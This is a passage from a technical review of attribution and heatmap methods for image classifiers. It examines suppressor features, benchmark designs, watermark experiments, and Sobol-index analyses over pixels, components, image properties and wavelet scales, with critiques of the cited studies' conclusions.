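No explanation method was best overall. Most did worse with smoothed background noise than with white noise, as the researchers had predicted. With smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all of them on the rigid and XOR problems. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on XOR but worse on the rigid problem, where the shape moves. Networks with similar accuracy could also produce very different heatmaps.

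The backgrounds are harder to compare than they seem because the researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes to reach a target accuracy. The table gives the weight of the shape in each image, between 0 and 1, and the accuracy of the fully connected network.

| Problem | Shape weight, white noise | Shape weight, smoothed noise | Accuracy, white noise | Accuracy, smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
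| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 0.375 | 88.9% | 99.5% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Only XOR has the same weight for both backgrounds. In the other problems, the shapes are also fainter in the smoothed images, which could explain some of the poorer heatmaps. Yet the network was more accurate on the smoothed images, probably because it could use the surrounding pixels, which are suppressors, to estimate and remove the background inside the shape.

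XOR also conflicts with the group's own definition of importance. Each shape is lighter in half the images of each class and darker in the other half, so no single pixel in it is associated with the label. Yet Clark and colleagues state that the planted pixels in this problem are the ones statistically associated with the label. A perfect measure of marginal association would give an entirely black heatmap, which would be scored as wrong on the benchmark. The total indices could detect these pixels, although each would be dim because the other pixels in the shape carry the same information.

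Dataset heatmaps of τ′ would suit the three problems in which the shapes stay in place. Clark and colleagues could not make an average heatmap for the rigid problem because it has no fixed pattern to compare the heatmap with.

### A method designed to ignore suppressors

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to combine the activation pattern with explanations of single images. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around the image being explained, as LIME does. It then weights the training images by their similarity to that image and scores each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output.

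In their example, the label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the three features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so x₃ is a suppressor. In simulations, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

Gjølbye and colleagues also present a proof that the score of x₃ is exactly zero, but it uses the covariances of the whole dataset, without the similarity weighting. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d all have variance 1 and the linear model's weights are 1, 0 and −1. With a Gaussian weighting of variance 1, the three scores are in the ratio 5 : 1 : −2. They approach 1 : 0 : 0 only when the neighbourhood is very wide, and return to the original weights when it is very narrow. The choice of width is therefore a trade-off between removing suppressors and describing the individual image.

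On the XOR and rigid problems, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods, though edge detectors matched or beat it on the rigid problem with smoothed noise. However, the researchers chose each method's settings by comparing its heatmaps with the planted shapes in a validation set, which nobody can do with real photographs. This tuning also favours PatternLocal, because it had four settings and several competitors had none.

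The results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the class depended on whether the lesions were compact or irregular. PatternLocal had an earth mover's distance of 0.166, where lower is better, compared with 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for integrated gradients. About 97 per cent of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 89 per cent for integrated gradients. PatternLocal had the lowest distance only when the researchers removed all regions with importance of 0.9 or less.

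### Watermarks that do and don't predict the class

In a well-known success story for heatmaps, a photographer's watermark appeared mostly on pictures of horses. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the watermark, which seemed to show that the classifier had learned to rely on it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps can support this conclusion.

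The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a faint watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. In a second, it appeared on half of each, and a third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score for separating the classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class.

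The researchers then applied five explanation methods to photographs in the test set, with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area received about twice the average importance, regardless of the training set. Among networks trained with watermarks, its presence in the test image explained 61 to 70 per cent of the variation in the area's relative importance. Whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The area received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

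Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image, not what the network has learned. This conclusion is too strong for the networks trained without watermarks. Their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output, and a heatmap that highlights it may be correct.

In a follow-up experiment that is harder to explain away, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the accuracy was similar, but one of the two versions of relevance propagation and a gradient-based form of SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than before the watermark was added. Integrated gradients did so in two of the three training settings. These methods depend on the numbers that encode a colour,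 whereas total indices of a fixed classifier don't depend on the encoding because they compare its outputs for two pictures.

Clark and colleagues had each test photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have measured the watermark's effect directly. If the watermark appears on half the images at random, its total index is a quarter of the mean squared difference between the outputs for the two versions. The index would measure how strongly the watermark affects each network's output, but not whether the watermark predicts the class.

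### Does a pixel deserve a score because the network uses it?

The obvious reply to all these tests is the earlier functional argument that suppressors should get a score because the network uses them. In XAI-TRIS, the fully connected networks were more accurate with smoothed noise than with white noise, and a heatmap would need to highlight the background pixels to show why.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model's output may be useful for debugging. But like Haufe and colleagues, they argue that studying a model without its data is not enough. Their example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model can use the patient's sex to correct the marker, even if the disease is equally common in men and women. A doctor who sees that sex is important to the model may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

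The doctor would be drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct score. Recording a patient's sex incorrectly would make the model's prediction worse, and whoever maintains the model should know this. So a poor result for τ′ on these benchmarks would not show that τ′ describes the network badly.

Wilming and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, keeping only the features that are both important to the model and associated with the label. This would remove the wall pixel in the earlier lighting case, but on the XOR images it would remove every pixel. Showing the two heatmaps side by side avoids this loss.

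### Planting a function instead of a pattern

A test that fits the reply needs a known function, so that the correct score of each feature follows from how the function uses it. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, use such a test. Their inputs are artificial maps of sea surface temperature, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose correlations come from real measurements. The target is a sum with one term per grid cell:

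F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_D(x_D)

Each Cᵢ is a jagged curve made of straight pieces. The correct score of cell i in a given map is Cᵢ(xᵢ), its contribution to the sum.

Krell and colleagues made datasets with increasingly strong correlations, trained several networks on each, and compared the networks' heatmaps with the correct scores and with one another. Strong correlation could greatly increase the disagreement between heatmaps of networks trained for the same task. The results suggest that this happens mainly because the networks learned different functions that give nearly the same predictions, rather than because the explanation methods described the networks less accurately.

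This limits what we can conclude from the planted function. If a network makes the same predictions in another way, its heatmap should differ from the planted scores, and that difference is not an error in the explanation. Krell and colleagues turn the disagreement into a check that requires no ground truth. One can train several networks on real data and compare their heatmaps, and a large spread is a sign that correlated features may be affecting the explanations.

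The design could also test total indices. Because F is a sum of separate terms, the exact τ′ of each cell is the variance of its own term, Var(Cᵢ(xᵢ)), whatever the correlations. Estimated heatmaps could be compared directly with these values, and variation in the heatmaps between networks would then show how differently the networks use the same cells.

Scoring blocks of neighbouring cells instead of single cells substantially reduced the disagreement and brought the heatmaps closer to the correct scores. The earlier nine-pixel example suggests why. A network that averages the nine pixels and one that uses only the centre pixel have very different heatmaps, but the whole block has an index of 1 for both networks.

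When pixels are grouped, a block that contains both an informative pixel and its suppressor gets a single high score, so the heatmap no longer shows that part of the block is unrelated to the label. Block size also matters. In earlier work on a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others found that explanations at different scales could lead to opposite conclusions about what the network was doing.

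## Case studies: replacing pixels by less correlated factors

Grouping pixels into blocks hides the correlation inside each block, but neighbouring blocks are often still correlated because they show the same surface. One can instead compute indices for pixel combinations that are uncorrelated with each other in the data, or for properties of the whole image, such as brightness, that the analyst varies independently.

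### Drawing every pixel separately

The simplest approach is to keep the pixels and ignore their correlation, as Hoyt and Owen did with handwritten digits. Their network had one convolutional layer and recognised 98.5 per cent of new digits. They drew the 784 pixels independently from each of 13 distributions: random black or white, random grey, each pixel's values over all images, and, for each of the ten digits, each pixel's values over the images of that digit.

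The mean dimensions for scores range from 1.35 to 1.92 over all 13 distributions, so interactions among 100 or more pixels must account for less than 1 per cent of the variance. If their share were s, the mean dimension would be at least 1 + 99s.

The estimated mean dimensions of the probabilities ranged from 2.83 to 36.12, apart from two impossible values. The estimates for the probability of "1" were 4,109 with random grey pixels and 936 with random black and white pixels, but a function of 784 pixels cannot have a mean dimension above 784. The probability of "1" hardly varies on such noise, so the estimates are unreliable because they involve dividing by a variance close to zero.

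The 13 distributions give similar results for scores, which Hoyt and Owen find reassuring. But all 13 leave out the correlations between pixels, so their agreement can't show how those correlations would change the results. In the earlier block of nine similar pixels, the mean brightness has a variance of 1.01 on real images. Drawing the pixels independently makes bright and dark values mostly cancel, which reduces the variance to 0.12. This weakens the effect of a broad stroke or surface by a factor of eight here, but not the effect of a single pixel.

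Treating pixels as independent can also create interactions that have little to do with real images. Suppose a network outputs the square of the block's mean. With independent Gaussian pixels, interactions between pairs of pixels account for eight ninths of the output variance, and the mean dimension is 1.89. On real images, the same output depends almost entirely on one shared signal.

### A layer that turns components back into pixels

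Hahn and colleagues replaced the pixels with principal components. One can write any image x exactly as

x = m + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_d v_d

Here m is the average image, vᵢ is the pattern of component i, and zᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the image. The amounts zᵢ are uncorrelated over the whole dataset.

Hahn and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary photographs and then added a layer at the front that applies this formula, because training a new network on the components would have produced a different network to explain. The added layer rebuilds the pixels from the component values and passes them to the original network, so the output for every photograph stays the same. The swap estimator then works as before, except that it exchanges one component's value between two photographs, which adds a faint pattern to the whole image instead of changing one pixel.

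In the nine-pixel example, the largest component is the block's mean, apart from scaling, so the network that squares this mean has a mean dimension of 1 when the features are components. A network that squares one pixel has a mean dimension of 1 when the features are pixels but more than 1 when they are components, because a pixel's value mixes several components. The mean dimension therefore depends on the choice of features as well as on the network, so the values for digits and for photographs are not directly comparable.

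For CIFAR-10, the target was again the loss for the true class. Hahn and colleagues compared three kinds of network, then five versions of ResNet with different numbers of layers.

| Comparison | Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three designs | LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| | DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| | ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |
| ResNet by depth | ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4% |
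| | ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5% |
| | ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0% |
| | ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.2% |
| | ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2% |

The mean dimension grew during training. Among the ResNets, it also rose with depth up to about 50 layers, then levelled off. Hahn and colleagues suggest that this plateau might indicate how complex a network a task needs, but they leave the question open. Depth is not the only influence, since ResNet-18 has a higher mean dimension than the much deeper DenseNet-121.

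ResNet-101 appears twice with different results, probably from separate training runs. Its two test errors differ by 2 percentage points, more than the whole range in the depth series, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. A high mean dimension also does not necessarily reflect anything the network has learned. In another experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave small networks random weights and 200 independent inputs. The mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with the hyperbolic tangent.

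### Uncorrelated components can still be dependent

Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. Photographs differ in contrast, and high contrast makes many components large at once, some positive and some negative. Suppose half the photographs are flat and grey, with two components both equal to 0. In the other half, each of these components is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The components are uncorrelated, but if one is 0, so is the other. Half of all swaps combine a value from a flat photograph with one from a high-contrast photograph, a combination that never occurs in the data.

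A network that outputs z₁² + z₂² measures the contrast, and its output has variance 1. Each component's τ² is 0 because the other component determines the contrast. Each τ′ is 0.25, so the two sum to 0.5, although a mean dimension can never be less than 1.

The same thing seems to have happened in the CIFAR-10 study. Hahn and colleagues estimated the mean dimension of each neuron in LeNet-5 and averaged the results by layer. With ReLU, the averages before activation were 0.90 for the second convolutional layer and 0.79 and 0.89 for the two fully connected layers. The most likely cause is dependence between the components. The average for the first convolutional layer was 0.999, as expected, because that layer is a linear function of the pixels, and for linear functions it is enough that the components are uncorrelated. The mean dimensions of whole networks could be wrong for the same reason,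 and Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the components are not strictly independent. They recommend the method for comparing networks and following their training.

A component's index also doesn't refer to a single pixel. If two pixels always match, a network that uses only the left one and a network that uses only the right one depend on the same component, so they get identical indices. This avoids arbitrarily showing one pixel as bright and its duplicate as dark, but a developer can no longer find out which pixel the network uses. One could distribute each component's index over the pixels in its pattern, much as disentangled importance does, but an unused pixel would then receive part of the index. Hahn and colleagues used the components only to compute the mean dimension, not to make heatmaps.

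### Tilt, rotation and light in a factory

Analysts can avoid dependence between inputs by choosing the features themselves. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) studied a ResNet18 that classifies photographs of aluminium welds as good or as showing one of five defects. They made 1,000 altered versions of one photograph, independently drawing for each a brightness factor between 0 and 2, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a tilt of up to 20 degrees either way. The target was the log-odds of a class probability.

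They fitted a polynomial to the 1,000 outputs instead of swapping values. They chose its terms to be uncorrelated under the distributions of the three factors, so the variances of the terms add up. With three factors and terms up to the fourth order, the polynomial has only 35 coefficients to estimate.

Bahr and colleagues report the share of each factor alone and of each combination of factors. A factor's total index is the sum of all the shares that involve it.

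| Factor | Share alone | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 | 0.689 |
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.424 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.297 |

The paper's text gives brightness and rotation an influence of 0.03 each, but in its table 0.03 is the share of the interaction between the two. This matters because brightness is involved in more than two fifths of the variance, much of it together with tilt.

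An engineer could conclude that fixing the camera's angle should come before improving the lighting. A pixel heatmap would not show this, because tilting the camera moves every part of the picture at once. But the three indices don't show whether the network relies on the weld or on the metal beside it. They also apply to only one photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for others. The network's training data included no artificially altered images, and a brightness factor of 0 makes the picture black, so some of the variance comes from conditions that a factory would never allow.

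The other experiment used only real photographs, whereas swapping pixels creates artificial images. It tested a classifier that BMW uses to check whether workers have fitted the correct emblem to a car. The researchers turned an emblem to different angles under an adjustable lamp and took 100 photographs. Rotation alone accounted for 0.368 of the variance, brightness alone for 0.229, and their interaction for 0.403, so the total indices are 0.771 for rotation and 0.632 for brightness. Using real photographs kept the sample small, and the polynomial fitted much less well than it did for the weld, with a relative error of 0.23 instead of 0.057.

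### Colour and lighting in photographs of skin

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI*, Vannucci, Coppolecchia and Siciliano (2026) applied the same idea to a whole test set. They trained a DenseNet-121 to separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. They then varied five properties of each of the 935 test images independently and analysed the effect on the predicted probability of melanoma. This took 1,792 runs per image, or almost 1.7 million in total. The table shows the averages over all images.

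| Property | Range | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | ±0.1 of the colour circle | 0.381 | 0.524 |
| Brightness | ±50% | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| Saturation | ±50% | 0.113 | 0.195 |
| Contrast | ±20% | 0.065 | 0.110 |
| Sharpness | ±20% | 0.009 | 0.022 |

Altering the image changed its diagnosis in 14.2 per cent of cases on average, and in 19.9 per cent of cases for melanomas. For one melanoma, the predicted probability was 0.85 with the hue shifted fully one way and 0.58 with it shifted fully the other.

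A heatmap of single pixels could easily fail to show this weakness because of dilution. If a network responded only to the average colour of an image of 128 by 128 matching pixels, the size used here, each pixel's normalised τ′ would be about four billionths.

The ranking depends heavily on the chosen ranges. If a property affects the output linearly, the output variance it causes grows with the square of its range. Contrast varied by only 20 per cent, and giving it the same 50 per cent range as brightness would then make its variance about six times as large, which could move it above hue. The hue range is also wide, because a tenth of the colour circle is 36 degrees, enough to turn pure red into orange. Vannucci and colleagues regard their ranges as clinically plausible, but a clinic would have to measure how much its own cameras vary.

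Training could also explain part of the ranking. The researchers randomly changed the contrast of the training images by up to 20 per cent, the same range as in the test, but did not change their hue or brightness. The index for contrast may be low because this training worked. That would support their recommendation to vary hue and brightness during training as well, which they have not yet tested.

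They also conclude that the network is an expert on shapes but confused by colour, which the data can't support either. None of the five properties changes a lesion's shape. The network also scored only 0.72 at separating melanoma from other lesions, where 0.5 is chance, so it is doubtful that the network is an expert on anything. As further support, they report that Shapley values rank the five properties in the same order, but they computed these values from the same altered images and outputs, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

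Two design choices affect how well the averages apply in practice. Vannucci and colleagues divided by each image's output variance before averaging, so an image whose diagnosis never changes counts as much as one whose diagnosis changes often. They also varied the five properties independently, although a yellowish lamp in a clinic may change hue, saturation and brightness together. They acknowledge that the indices could underestimate such combined effects.

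### Fine and coarse detail

Brightness and hue apply to the whole image, so their indices contain no information about location. A wavelet transform keeps some of this information by splitting the image into coefficients, each of which describes detail of a certain size and direction at a certain place. The finest level covers detail 1 to 2 pixels wide, the next covers 2 to 4 pixels, and so on, until only a small, blurred version of the image remains.

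Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, adapted the Sobol attribution method to these coefficients. They place a 28 by 28 grid of mask values over the transform of one image, weaken each group of coefficients by a random amount, turn the result back into an image and run the network on it. They then compute the total index of each mask value with Jansen's estimator, as in the original method.

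In a photograph of a fox, the heatmap of ordinary image regions highlighted an ear and a hind leg. The wavelet heatmap also showed that the network used both the fine fur and the larger outline of the ear, but only the overall shape of the leg. Networks trained to resist small disturbances relied more on coarse detail than ordinary networks did. A developer can use the scale of these details to judge whether a prediction would stay the same with a blurrier or noisier camera, which their location alone doesn't show.

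The wavelet heatmaps scored well on 100 ImageNet photographs, but not after Kasmi and colleagues summed the indices across scales to get a heatmap of ordinary image regions.

| Heatmap | µFidelity, VGG16 | µFidelity, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, image regions | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| Wavelet | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Wavelet, summed over scales | 0.016 | −0.037 | 0.178 | 0.221 |

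Better explanations have higher µFidelity and lower deletion scores. The summed version had the worst deletion score on all four networks tested, although Kasmi and colleagues describe it as similar to existing methods. They attribute the full version's advantage to the importance of coarse scales. Removing coarse coefficients degrades the whole image, so a ranking that simply put them first might also do well and would be a useful baseline.

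The method also takes a lot of computation. Even with only 8 pairs of masks, it runs the classifier 8 × 786 = 6,288 times per image. With 8 ordinary random pairs, the standard error for a group of coefficients with a linear effect would be about 42 per cent. Kasmi and colleagues judged 8 pairs sufficient partly by looking at the heatmaps.

Scales are easiest to interpret in aerial photographs, where they correspond to distances on the ground. In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) used the wavelet method to study why detectors of rooftop solar panels fail on pictures from a new source. Their dataset includes 7,686 installations photographed by both Google and the French mapping agency, so they could change the camera while keeping the roof almost the same. The images have a resolution of 20 centimetres per pixel, so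 the finest wavelet level corresponds to details 20 to 40 centimetres wide. They used this analysis to design a way of altering the training images that made the detector more robust than competing methods did.

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) gives an example from the same application, but instead of total indices it uses gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients. A network detected a solar panel in one picture but missed the same panel in a less noisy picture from another source. The ordinary heatmap showed little about the cause. The wavelet heatmap suggested that the network had relied on fine noise in the first picture that was missing from the second. Adding similar noise to the second picture and running the network again would test this explanation.
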